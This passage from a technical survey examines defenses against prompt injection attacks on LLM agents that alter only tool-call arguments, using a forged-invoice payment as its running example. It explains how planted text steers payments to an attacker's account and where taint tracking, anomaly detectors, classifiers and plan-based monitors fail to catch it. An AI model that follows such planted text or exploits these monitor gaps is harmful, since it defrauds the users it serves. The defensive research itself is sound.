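The second row shows how over-tainting reduces task completion. An ordinary agent with labels completed little more than a third of the banking tasks and a fifth of the Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss by hiding untrusted text in variables, and its completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same checks. It did worse on the travel tasks, where the policies were lenient and GPT-4o struggled to use variables. With o1, a reasoning model, the average advantage grew to 16 points.

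Newer models would presumably handle variables better still, but part of the loss does not depend on the model. Costa and colleagues classed 43.8% of the banking tasks as data dependent, meaning that the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. Many of these tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. Reading the file taints the conversation, so the policy blocks the payment, as its designers intended.

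The benchmark counted 160 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and three against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected the three and judged that none had really succeeded. For example, the benchmark sometimes counted a call that the policy had stopped, and it also counted attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

### The policy that did not look at the recipient

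That result provides very little evidence about argument-only attacks because the `send_money` policy in these tests ignored the labels on the arguments. The policy, described in the paper's appendix, checked only whether the agent had decided to make the payment in a trusted context.

The tested version would let the delegated Harlow payment go to the attacker. The planner finds the invoice and stores it unopened in a variable. It queries the quarantined model for the account number and receives a second variable, which contains 9020 and carries the label U. It then calls `send_money` with that variable as the recipient. The planner has read no untrusted text, so the conversation is still trusted and the policy allows the payment.

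FIDES labeled the recipient correctly throughout, and its policy could have checked that label. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar fix for a related weakness, in which planted text makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, and their general description of the system includes a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. However, the completion rates in the table come from the lenient policies. A rule that protected the recipient would also block legitimate payments whose recipient the quarantined model had extracted, and the published figures do not account for those blocked payments.

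### What the labels guarantee

The formal guarantee for FIDES is a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public and may differ in what is secret. Let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took when it started from d₁. Explicit secrecy means that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public, so the secrets have not flowed into public data. Reading "trusted" for "public" and "untrusted" for "secret" gives the version that matters for a payment:

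**If d₁ and d₂ agree on all trusted data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all trusted data.**

If the email in the Harlow case had contained a different account number and the agent had taken the same steps, no value labelled T would have changed. A policy that requires the recipient to be labelled T therefore excludes recipients that came from the email.

The phrase "the same steps" limits the property to data that flows along the path the agent took. It does not cover influence on which path the agent took. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that includes such influence, but rejected it because it would forbid most useful work after an agent had read anything sensitive. *The LLMbda Calculus* states more broadly that, in its own formal language, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

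According to Kolluri and colleagues, a group that includes several of the FIDES researchers, the guarantee holds when the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correctly specified. The system also treats the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted. A trusted label doesn't prove that a value is right, since a planner that has read nothing hostile can still pick the wrong payee.

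Correct labels are harder to obtain in practice than in a benchmark. For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any *AgentDojo* attack targeted it. A bank has no such list and must decide for itself whether, say, outsiders can influence the names in its payee records. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, though they warn that this weakens the guarantee. The warning is especially important for argument-only attacks, because the classifier that Choi and colleagues tested flagged none of their 108 data-injection attacks. A system that relied on it would have upgraded all of those documents to trusted.

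### Approvals that remove the label

When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user for approval instead of abandoning the task. Many agents ask before every action with consequences. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, uses read-only tools freely and asks before using others. Kolluri and colleagues argue that evaluations should count fewer interruptions as a benefit of labels, since an agent that uses them need only ask about calls that break a policy. Earlier evaluations compared label-based agents working without any approvals with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. In that comparison, labels reduced task completion by up to 30%.

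The agent Prudentia runs on top of FIDES, knows its policies, and tries to make plans that comply with them. On *AgentDojo*, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve actions, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from U to T. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten without asking the user to approve each call separately.

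This saving looks dangerous for a user worried about a changed account number. If the user endorses the invoice so that the agent can read it, the account ending in 9020 becomes trusted along with everything else in the email, and the policy on the recipient no longer has any effect. A request to approve the payment would at least have shown the user the recipient. The experiments do not show how often people would notice a bad value, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user always agreed. Endorsement may even be correct when the user has knowingly told the agent to rely on the invoice, and the labels then cannot stop a forged invoice.

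### Estimating influence from the log

Other researchers have tried to limit the spread of taint by finding which texts in a model's context affected its output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that identifies the messages that influence a response, regenerates the response from those messages alone, and gives it only their labels. If the agent can produce the same recipient without the invoice in its context, the recipient doesn't need to carry the invoice's taint.

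*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, which uses the log after a run to estimate whether untrusted text influenced a sensitive call, without changing the run itself. It checks for three kinds of influence. The text may appear in the call, perhaps reworded. It may have affected the decision to make the call without appearing in it. Or the agent may have saved the text to memory and used it in a later session. To track text saved this way, NeuroTaint stores the label with it and restores the label on retrieval.

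NeuroTaint looks for reused text with four comparisons, from the most exact to the loosest. It first adds a unique marker to each outside source and looks for that marker in the call. It then measures how many characters the source and the call have in common, in order, as a share of the shorter text. The last two comparisons use an embedding model to compare meaning, first with the whole source and then with small chunks of it. If all four find nothing, a language model compares the real history with one in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source, and estimates whether the agent would still have made the same call.

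These comparisons work better on prose than on payment details. An agent that copies an account number into a call normally doesn't copy the marker with it. The second comparison raises an alarm at an overlap of 15%. If it runs character by character, two shared digits in the right order are a 25% overlap for an eight-digit account number, so almost any email with a few numbers in it could count as the source.

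Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive tool call. In the other half, the source and the call both occur but are unconnected. The researchers ran each scenario five times with an agent using GPT-4.1 mini, and counted it as flagged if the detector raised an alarm in at least three runs. They compared the detector with a baseline derived from FIDES, which mostly treats any route from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence.

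| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Influence: text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence: on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence: other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No influence, but same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
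| No influence: other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

Overall, NeuroTaint flagged 93.5% of the scenarios with influence and 8% of those without. The baseline did no better than guessing, flagging 54% of the scenarios with influence and 53% of those without. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with the detection rate, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

The gap overstates the weakness of FIDES. The real system is designed to keep untrusted data from reaching a tool, so it assumes influence wherever influence is possible, and TaintBench counts that caution as an error. The baseline also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a poor fit with their tools than a failure of the method. Without those four, both rates rise, to about 68% and 66%, but the baseline is still close to guessing. The two systems scored almost the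 same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of influence.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the call merely concerned the same topic as the source. When an agent pays a bill after reading about it, the call will nearly always share a topic with the source.

None of the benchmark's 200 negative scenarios contains outside text that legitimately sets an argument, which is also the case that matters most for honest payments. Since the real £240 and a forged £420 both come from the email, NeuroTaint would presumably flag both. Cai and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a flow is harmful, but they also tried giving that decision to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, kept 179 of the 187 true detections and dismissed all 16 false ones. However, they instructed it to treat every source as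 untrusted or sensitive, and no scenario had a legitimate flow, so it never had to distinguish an honest amount from a forged one.

With a stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent refusing some attacks before they reached the sensitive call, so the lower rate partly reflects attacks that were never carried out. NeuroTaint takes only a quarter of a second per unit of execution, but it analyzes runs after they finish. It could help an investigator trace a bank transfer to the email responsible, but it couldn't stop the transfer.

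### Changing the model's internal state

A language model's internal activity may provide better evidence of influence than its log. *Readable Before Actionable* tested whether models internally distinguish an instruction they should follow from text they should only process. It presented each of 60 pieces of content as an instruction and as data, with and without quotation marks, in several wordings. It then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. The hardest test used the reverse of the training data's link between role and formatting. On that test, the classifier scored a random instruction above a random piece of data about 92% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier given only features such as length and punctuation.

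The researchers next changed the state to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They subtracted the average state for data from the average state for instructions, which gives a direction d, scaled to length 1. While the model was running, they moved its state h back along that direction:

**h ← h − λ · max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) · d**

⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the state lies in the "instruction" direction, μ is the average of that measure on harmless prompts, and λ is the strength of the edit. The edit leaves states at or below the harmless average unchanged. With λ = 1, it would return states above the average to it. The researchers used λ = 32, which pushes those states far below it.

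In the six-tool test described earlier, the edit cut the model's use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%. Accuracy on clean tool results fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.2%, as did the share of well-formed calls, from 98.1% to 97.6%. Few other results address corrupted arguments this directly.

Directions learned in one setting had little effect in another. In *AgentDojo*'s Slack application, the direction learned from artificial prompts left the attack success rate almost unchanged (33.8%, compared with 34.6% without the edit), while a direction learned from successful and failed attacks in Slack itself lowered it to 21.2%. The edit reduced the success rate of direct commands from 85.1% to 8.5%, but that of commands with a concealed meaning only from 74.2% to 62.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack adapted to the defence succeeded slightly more often with the edit (27.4%) than without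 it (26.3%).

The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model cannot apply it. The adversarial arguments in the tool test were worded like commands, such as an order to send an email to the attacker's address. An invoice with a false account number contains no command, so the model may already treat the number as data. In that case, moving the model's internal state away from "instruction" would not keep the number out of the tool call.

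## Can a corrupted value be recognised because it is unusual?

A detector can also use anomaly detection, which ignores where a value came from and compares it with past values of the same argument. If a household has paid the same eleven accounts for three years, a payment to the account ending in 9020, which is not one of them, deserves a second look, whoever supplied the number. In its simplest form, this method needs only a record of past calls, with no labels on data and no access to the model. However, a thief can often choose a value that looks ordinary, and honest users regularly do something new.

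### Models of normal values

The method comes from intrusion detection in ordinary software. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003) built a detector that also scores the arguments of a program's system calls, to catch attacks that leave the order of the calls unchanged. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* reports that the detector was more effective and more precise than earlier systems.

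*Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes a later version from the same research group. This version uses four kinds of model to build a separate profile for each system call in each program. The last column of the table shows how each model would probably treat the corrupted Harlow recipient if a bank trained it on a household's past payments.

| Model | What it learns | Result for the account ending in 9020 |
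|---|---|---|
| String length | Average length and how much it varies | Normal: as long as any other account number |
| Character distribution | How unevenly a typical value uses its characters | Normal: an ordinary mix of digits |
| Structure | The pattern of character types, such as letters, then digits | Normal: the same pattern as Harlow's real account |
| Known values | The set of values seen so far, if that set is stable | Unusual, if the household rarely adds payees |

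The length model uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average. If past values have mean length μ and variance σ², a longer value of length l gets the score:

**p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²**

With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a string of 70 characters scores 25/2,500, or 0.01, which is low enough to be suspicious. A designer could apply the same formula to money. Suppose a household's plumbing bills average £180 with a standard deviation of £80. A forged bill for £420 scores (80/240)², or about 0.11, which is unremarkable. One for £2,000 scores about 0.002. A range check of this kind limits how much a thief can take in one payment, but the thief can still take substantial amounts below that limit.

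The known-values model first checks whether the values form a stable set. If the number of distinct values levels off as more calls arrive, the model stores the set and rejects anything outside it. If new values keep appearing, it treats them as arbitrary identifiers and accepts everything. It could therefore protect a household that pays the same bills every month, but it would raise no alarms for one that is renovating and keeps hiring new tradespeople.

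A Bayesian network, which is a graph of conditional probabilities, combines the four scores. It gives less weight to a model whose training values varied widely, and to the character test when the string is short. Mutz and colleagues raised an alarm when the resulting probability of an anomaly passed 50%.

On a standard set of recorded attacks from 1999, the system caught all 25 attacks on four programs and raised 39 false alarms in 127,635 system calls. A detector that checked only call sequences missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. On the group's own mail server, the system raised 15 false alarms in five days.

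However, those attacks were much easier to spot than a changed account number. All 25 exploited buffer overflows, which typically put long strings of machine code where a file name should be. The same recordings also included intruders who read secret information that a misconfigured system had left open. Mutz and colleagues did not count these cases because every call looked normal, so the detector could not detect them. They say that an attack using values indistinguishable from normal ones will go undetected.

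### Relations between arguments, and the history of a user

A value can be ordinary in itself and still be wrong for the run it appears in. Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar (2006), in *Dataflow anomaly detection*, therefore learned relations between the arguments of different system calls. Their example is the archiving program tar, which should read only files in the directory the user named on the command line. Reading from any other directory breaks this relation, even though no directory is suspicious on its own. They found that such relations exposed many attacks that earlier detectors had missed.

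For the bank agent, the equivalent relation would be that the recipient in `send_money` matches the account number returned by the payee lookup. The payment to 9020 violates this relation even if the digits look ordinary, and the relation holds equally for a customer who joined yesterday. It does not help with a delegated value, because the learned relation would then be that the recipient matches the number on the invoice, and a forged invoice satisfies that.

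Per-user history is a less reliable guide. Mutz and colleagues recount that Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection design profiled people, using data such as their login times and the files they opened. Research then moved to profiling programs, because people change their behaviour suddenly and are hard to characterise. Applying anomaly detection to agents brings that problem back, because an agent's payments depend on what somebody wants that week, whereas a program's code limits what it normally does.

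### A classifier for tool-call traffic

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* tested how much a trained classifier can learn from an agent's calls. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, and supplied 605 clean sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Both tool inputs and outputs were false in 81.9% of the attacked sessions, only the outputs in 11.1%, and only the inputs in 7.2%.

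The study compared two sets of features, metadata and content. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a short numerical code computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. For the content features, a language model turned the text of the arguments and the text of the response into one list of 384 numbers each, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Some classifiers were graph neural networks, which treat a session as a network of linked calls. The others ignored the links and used a summary of all the calls.

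The study's main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would yield 0.5. With metadata alone, a graph network called GraphSAGE reached only 0.640. The table shows the results with content features.

| Classifier | AUROC | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
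| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Neural network without links | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |

Logistic regression did as well as the best graph network, so the links between calls added little, and nearly all the useful evidence was in the text.

These scores come from a protocol in which no task appears in both the training and the test data. Splitting the sessions at random raised the AUROC of one graph network from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata, and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content. Each task uses its own set of tools, so a classifier that has seen a task in training can recognise the task instead of the attack. Readers should check how the data was split before relying on a high score for this kind of detector.

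In one of the three training runs, GraphSAGE detected only 36.8% of argument-only attacks (21 of 57 sessions), compared with 86.9% of attacks that falsified both inputs and outputs. This was still better than chance, since flagging sessions at random at the same average false-alarm rate would have caught about six. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the numbers that represent the text. The high overall scores mostly reflect the detection of falsified tool responses, which require a compromised server.

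Another problem with the data is that the clean sessions came from eight language models, while every attacked session came from one, glm-4-flash. A classifier might therefore partly be recognising that model's style. The study found that metadata does not reveal the model, but it could not rule out that the text does.

These classifiers can also hardly be called anomaly detectors, because they learned from labelled attacks. Training on clean sessions first and then adding labels was not reliably better than training with labels from the start. With only 1% of the labels, both methods were close to guessing on RAS-Eval. The classifiers need the complete session, so they can audit it only after it ends.

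### Agent-Sentry's three layers

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that assesses each consequential call before it runs, using past values and the provenance of each argument. For every argument, the agent fills in two extra fields that give the value's source and state whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Software removes these fields before the tool runs. To check the agent's account, the detector also searches the raw tool results for the value.

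The first layer classifies the pattern of sources without interpreting the text. One version uses XGBoost with 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted tools and the number of sensitive values that do not appear in the user's request. It estimates the probability of an attack, then allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise passes it to the next layer. The other version uses 11 handwritten tests and searches past runs for combinations of results that occurred only in legitimate calls or only in malicious ones. If no known combination applies, it allows the call.

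The second layer is a list of values that each argument took in earlier runs without attacks. It lets a call through if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources. The list covers recipients, accounts, passwords and file references, but not amounts, web addresses or message text, because those change too often. This layer never blocks a call. If it finds an unfamiliar account number, for example, it passes the call to the third layer, a language model that compares it with the user's request and with excerpts from the outside text.

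In the delegated Harlow payment, the first layer would probably classify the call as ambiguous because the account number came from an email, and the second would classify it as unfamiliar. The judge is then supposed to determine whether the number appears in the descriptive part of the invoice or in a passage that contains instructions. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this will not reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the thief's account number in the usual place.

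The system was tested by replaying recorded runs from seven applications in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The original tasks yielded only 126 honest runs, so a larger collection, Agent-Sentry Bench, was also generated, with 3,299 honest and 2,081 attacked runs.

| Fitted on | Tested on | First layer | Honest runs allowed | Attacked runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Its held-out tasks | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
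| Agent-Sentry Bench | Its held-out tasks | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Original tasks | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Original tasks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks, plus some of the Bench | Held-out original tasks | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Original tasks | Held-out original tasks | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Original tasks | The same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

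The paper's headline figures, 94.3% of successful injections blocked and 95.1% of honest runs allowed, are in the last row, where the system had already seen every run it was tested on. Sequeira and colleagues chose this setting to compare fairly with defences whose handwritten policies also cover the whole benchmark. The held-out figures of 93.2% and 87.1% are a better guide to performance on new work.

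The system does worse on the original tasks because their requests tend to leave sensitive values to a file or message, while requests in Agent-Sentry Bench usually state at least one. A legitimate value delegated this way has the same pattern of sources as an injected one. In the Harlow example, the system would do best when the user typed the account number and worst when the number was only on the invoice.

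The list of known past values also settles fewer decisions than the design suggests. On Agent-Sentry Bench, it settled 0.8% of them in the XGBoost version and 15.0% in the rule-based one, while the judge settled 3.1% and 31.0%. Used alone with a carefully tuned prompt, the judge allowed 98.0% of honest runs and blocked 95.4% of attacked ones, about as good as the whole system. With an untuned prompt, those rates fell to 82.0% and 75.5%, which is a good reason not to rely on the judge alone.

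### How many of the blocked attacks changed only arguments?

Sequeira and colleagues group their results by application and give no separate figure for argument-only attacks. Their attacker goals come from *AgentDojo* and AgentDyn, where many require an action that the user never requested. They also tested three wordings of the injections and blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% with each, but the attacker's goals stayed the same.

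The detector blocked 94.3% of attacks overall, but it could have missed anywhere from none to roughly 41% of the argument-only attacks. The upper estimate uses the collection that *ToolFence* sorted, in which about 14% of attacks reused the task's own tools and changed a sensitive value. It assumes that the share was the same here and that all of the 5.7% of attacks that got through were of this kind.

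The first layer will probably also miss some attacks, because it relies on every injected action containing at least one value from an untrusted tool. This isn't the case when an email merely leads the agent to choose the wrong one of two saved payees.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even if the headline figures held in use, most alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. Let a be the share of runs that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

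**share of alarms that are real = d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))**

Suppose an attacker tampers with one run in 10,000. In a million runs, the detector catches about 94 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 4.9% of the 999,900 runs that were not attacked, which is about 48,995 false alarms. Only 94 of the roughly 49,089 alarms are real (0.19%), so a reviewer would go through about 520 alarms for each real attack.

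| Share of runs attacked | Alarms that are real, headline rates | Alarms that are real, held-out rates |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (as in the recorded test runs) | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68.1% | 44.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 16.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The first row shows why the problem is easy to overlook in a benchmark. Four-fifths of the recorded test runs contained an attack, so most alarms would be correct even if they were raised at random.

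If one run in 10,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.9% to about 0.009%, or one honest run in 10,600, for half the alarms to be real. A test with 126 honest runs is too small to confirm such a rate. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in those runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%.

The number of false alarms matters too. Three a day from a mail server are manageable, but a bank whose agents handle 100,000 honest tasks a day would get 4,900. If the bank blocked every flagged task, it would turn away about one honest customer in twenty. If it asked customers to confirm those tasks instead, they would learn to click "yes". Mutz and colleagues warned of much the same effect on system administrators.

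An alarm is still evidence of an attack, because at the headline rates it is about 19 times as likely in an attacked run as in an honest one. It raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 520. Those odds are too low to justify blocking a payment, but they could justify a second check that takes more time or resources, provided it does not make the same mistakes.

### Four hard cases

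An honest first payment to Harlow, a plumber, and a corrupted payment to account 9020 both go to an account the household has never paid, so the household's payment history can't be used to distinguish them. A bank could pool its customers' records, which might show that others have paid Harlow for years and that nobody has paid 9020. That would help with established firms, but not with a plumber who has just opened an account or a thief who uses an account with an ordinary history.

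In the Spotify task from the near-target benchmark, comparing the payment with earlier ones might reveal that the amount was changed from 50 to 51. If every earlier payment was exactly 50.0, then 51.0 is a new value, although a genuine price rise would trigger the same alarm. For a bill that varies by even a few units from month to month, a difference of one would not stand out. Agent-Sentry's list of known values does not include amounts.

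**A swap between two known payees.** Suppose planted text leads the agent to pay Harlow Plumbing Supplies instead of Harlow Plumbing. Both accounts are in the saved list and have a normal format, and the household has paid both before. All four models in the first table would accept the payment. Agent-Sentry's second layer would too, because the value is familiar and its source is trusted, so the call might never reach the judge. A model that learned each payee's usual amounts could help a little if the supply shop's bills are normally much smaller than the plumber's.

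Sequeira and colleagues give an example of an attack that misuses a familiar recipient. A user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection makes the agent email an address that other tasks use legitimately. Their system sends the call to the judge, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email. The judge could not block the Harlow swap for that reason, because the user did ask for a payment.

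When a user has no history, the detector has to use a model of normal behaviour built from other people. Account formats and typical amounts may transfer reasonably well, but each user has their own payees. When Mutz and colleagues tested their system on a simulated server, it treated a new user's first login as an attack. Agent-Sentry also wrongly blocks honest activity when the data is unfamiliar. Its XGBoost version allowed 96.4% of honest runs in its own collection but only 64.4% on the original tasks, which used the same tools. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks. Refitting on more familiar data does not help if there is too little of it. In the shopping application, which had only 11 honest runs in total, the version refitted partly on the original tasks allowed 36.4% of them.

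A long history can also mislead the detector. Mutz and colleagues wanted training data as free of anomalies as possible, and Sequeira and colleagues suggest updating their system periodically with newly observed runs. If the detector misses one corrupted payment and nobody reports it before the next update, 9020 becomes one of the household's known payees, and a second stolen payment to it looks more normal.

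## Can a call be checked against what the user asked for?

The attacker can't edit the user's request, so the request is a natural standard for judging the agent's calls. Some researchers have a language model read each proposed call and decide whether it serves the request. Others turn the request into constraints on the arguments before the agent reads any outside text, then use ordinary software to check each call against them. Either method can work well if the user typed the correct value, but if the agent has to get the value from an invoice, the request contains nothing to compare it with.

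### A model that judges each call

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether a call serves the user's task, instead of whether it looks harmful. In one of its examples, a user wants to email Alice to confirm a meeting, and the agent calls the right tool but enters Bob as the recipient, so the call does nothing for the user.

Task Shield uses a language model to extract a list of tasks, t₁ to tₙ, from the request. For each proposed call e, the model then gives a score c between 0 and 1 for how much the call contributes to each task. The total is:

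**C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)**

Task Shield blocks the call only if the total is 0, and gives the agent the reason so that it can try again. The model is instructed to give a score of 0 if the arguments are inconsistent with the task. But if it scores the payment to account 9020 at 0.3 because the payment does cover a plumbing bill, the call goes through. This low threshold is sensible for preparatory steps, such as searching for a file that may not exist, but less suitable for a payment, where one wrong value is enough to cause the harm.

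On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%, and benign utility rose from 69.07% to 73.20%. Nine of the 13 attacks that still succeeded were in the banking suite. That suite has 42 of the 85 attacks that *ToolFence* classified as reusing the task's own tools, so some of the nine may have changed only arguments. This is only a guess, because another 102 of the suite's attacks require an extra tool. The AgentPI results are clearer evidence of a weakness, since Task Shield was one of the eight defences that left the success rate of parameter manipulation high.

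### Constraints written before the agent reads anything

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule could allow `send_money` only if the recipient is a particular account and the amount is below £500. Software, rather than the language model, checks every call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

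Some of the necessary information arrives only during the task, so the model can propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy P′ allows. A solver, which is a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the agent's permissions. Any other update needs approval, so the permissions cannot grow without it, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that proposes the updates.

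Narrowing a policy can still help an attacker who changes only a call's arguments. Suppose the user names no account, so the first policy allows payments to any recipient. The agent opens a forged invoice, and the model proposes restricting the recipient to 9020. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so the solver accepts it without anyone's approval. Progent would then permit the theft and block the correct payment to 4471. The formal guarantee would still hold, because the first policy already allowed a payment to 9020.

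With GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before seeing any outside text. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. In the main test, these were approved automatically to simulate a careless user. A version with human review stopped every attack.

However, Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks in which planted text steers the agent to a different hotel. They argue that someone who controls the source of information could change the facts, and even a human could not detect the change. A forged invoice fits that description too, so the 1.0% is weak evidence of how Progent would handle one.

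In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the expected sequence of calls, with a checklist of parameter values for each. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, but planted text contains an instruction to book one from London to New York. Both bookings use the same tool, but the cities in the planted instruction don't match the checklist.

They also measured the cost of holding an agent to such a plan. The figures are for GPT-4o-mini on *AgentDojo*.

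| Version of DRIFT | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Plan that a model can extend | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Extendable plan, with conflicting instructions removed from tool results | 57.29% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan did especially badly on tasks that took three or more calls. The extendable version lets the agent make unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact someone else, a model checks whether the call fits the request. This recovered most of the lost utility, but the decision again depends on a model's judgment.

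### The constraints in the three Harlow requests

In all three versions of the Harlow payment, the user wants one payment for the October invoice. A careful reading of the request gives the same constraints on everything except the recipient:

- the tool is `send_money`, and the agent may use it once
- the amount equals the total on Harlow's October invoice
- the date equals the due date on that invoice

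| Version | Constraint on the recipient | What the detector compares with | Payment to 9020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value | recipient = 4471 | The request | Blocked |
| Recorded value | recipient = the saved account for "Harlow Plumbing" | The bank's payee list | Blocked, if the lookup is right |
| Delegated value | recipient = the account on the invoice | The invoice | Allowed |

When the user states a value, such as the account to pay, the check is exact. It accepts every honest payment and rejects any payment to another account, so the distance between the two distributions in the earlier bound on detectors is 1.

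For a recorded value, the detector needs a lookup to turn the name in the request into an account number. Software should do the lookup with the exact name, because an agent that has read the attacker's email might search for Harlow Plumbing Supplies instead. The lookup fails if Harlow isn't in the list yet. Progent's rules compare arguments with fixed values, so its first policy would have to allow any recipient, and Progent would narrow the policy after the lookup. If the agent opened the invoice before the lookup, Progent might already have narrowed the policy to the wrong account.

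For a delegated value, let I be the genuine invoice, I′ the forged one, and acct(·) the account number that an invoice gives. The two calls satisfy the same constraint:

**Honest run: recipient = acct(I)**

**Attacked run: recipient = acct(I′)**

The attacker has changed both the call and the standard for judging it, so the check passes in both runs and the distance is 0. A better model for reading the request would not help. Any evidence of the forgery has to come from somewhere else, such as the user's knowledge when they are asked to confirm the call.

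A forged amount passes in all three versions for the same reason. But if the user adds "it should be about £250", the detector has a rough limit that the attacker can't change.

### ToolFence's blueprint

*ToolFence* keeps strict constraints on values but lets a model add permissions for steps that the original plan missed. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the authenticated request and a reviewed list of tools, without any outside text. It writes a "blueprint" made up of capabilities, each of which permits a particular kind of call:

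**γ = (tool, operation, effect, r, E, κ, {pᵢ ↦ βᵢ})**

The effect is a category such as reading, communication or finance. The flag r says whether the agent can reuse the capability, E lists the evidence that the call must rest on, and κ is the number of calls allowed. Each parameter pᵢ has a binding βᵢ, which limits where its value may come from:

- **Attested:** the value must equal one in the request, or one in a trusted record that the software fixed before the run.
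- **Derived:** the value must appear in a specified field of the output from a specified tool, in the current session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because the parameter isn't sensitive.

For a recorded Harlow payment, the recipient could be attested from the payee record and the amount derived from the mail tool's output, with κ = 1. Attesting the recipient is safer than deriving it from a payee search, because if the search returns the whole list, a derived binding could accept any account in it, including the one for Harlow Plumbing Supplies.

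ToolFence limits how much it relies on the model's reading of the request. The model has to quote the words that justify a capability with consequences, and software checks that those words appear in the request. Software also fills in the operation and effect from the reviewed list of tools, so the model cannot label a payment as a harmless read.

A strict derived binding would block a correct value that the agent calculated, such as half the bill. If one search returns both Harlow's email and the attacker's, the binding has to identify the right message as well as the right tool, or the attacker's number will pass.

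### The monitor and the judge

The monitor that checks each call is ordinary software. It allows a call only if a capability γ satisfies four conditions:

**stage is right ∧ tool and effect match ∧ bindings hold ∧ uses remaining > 0**

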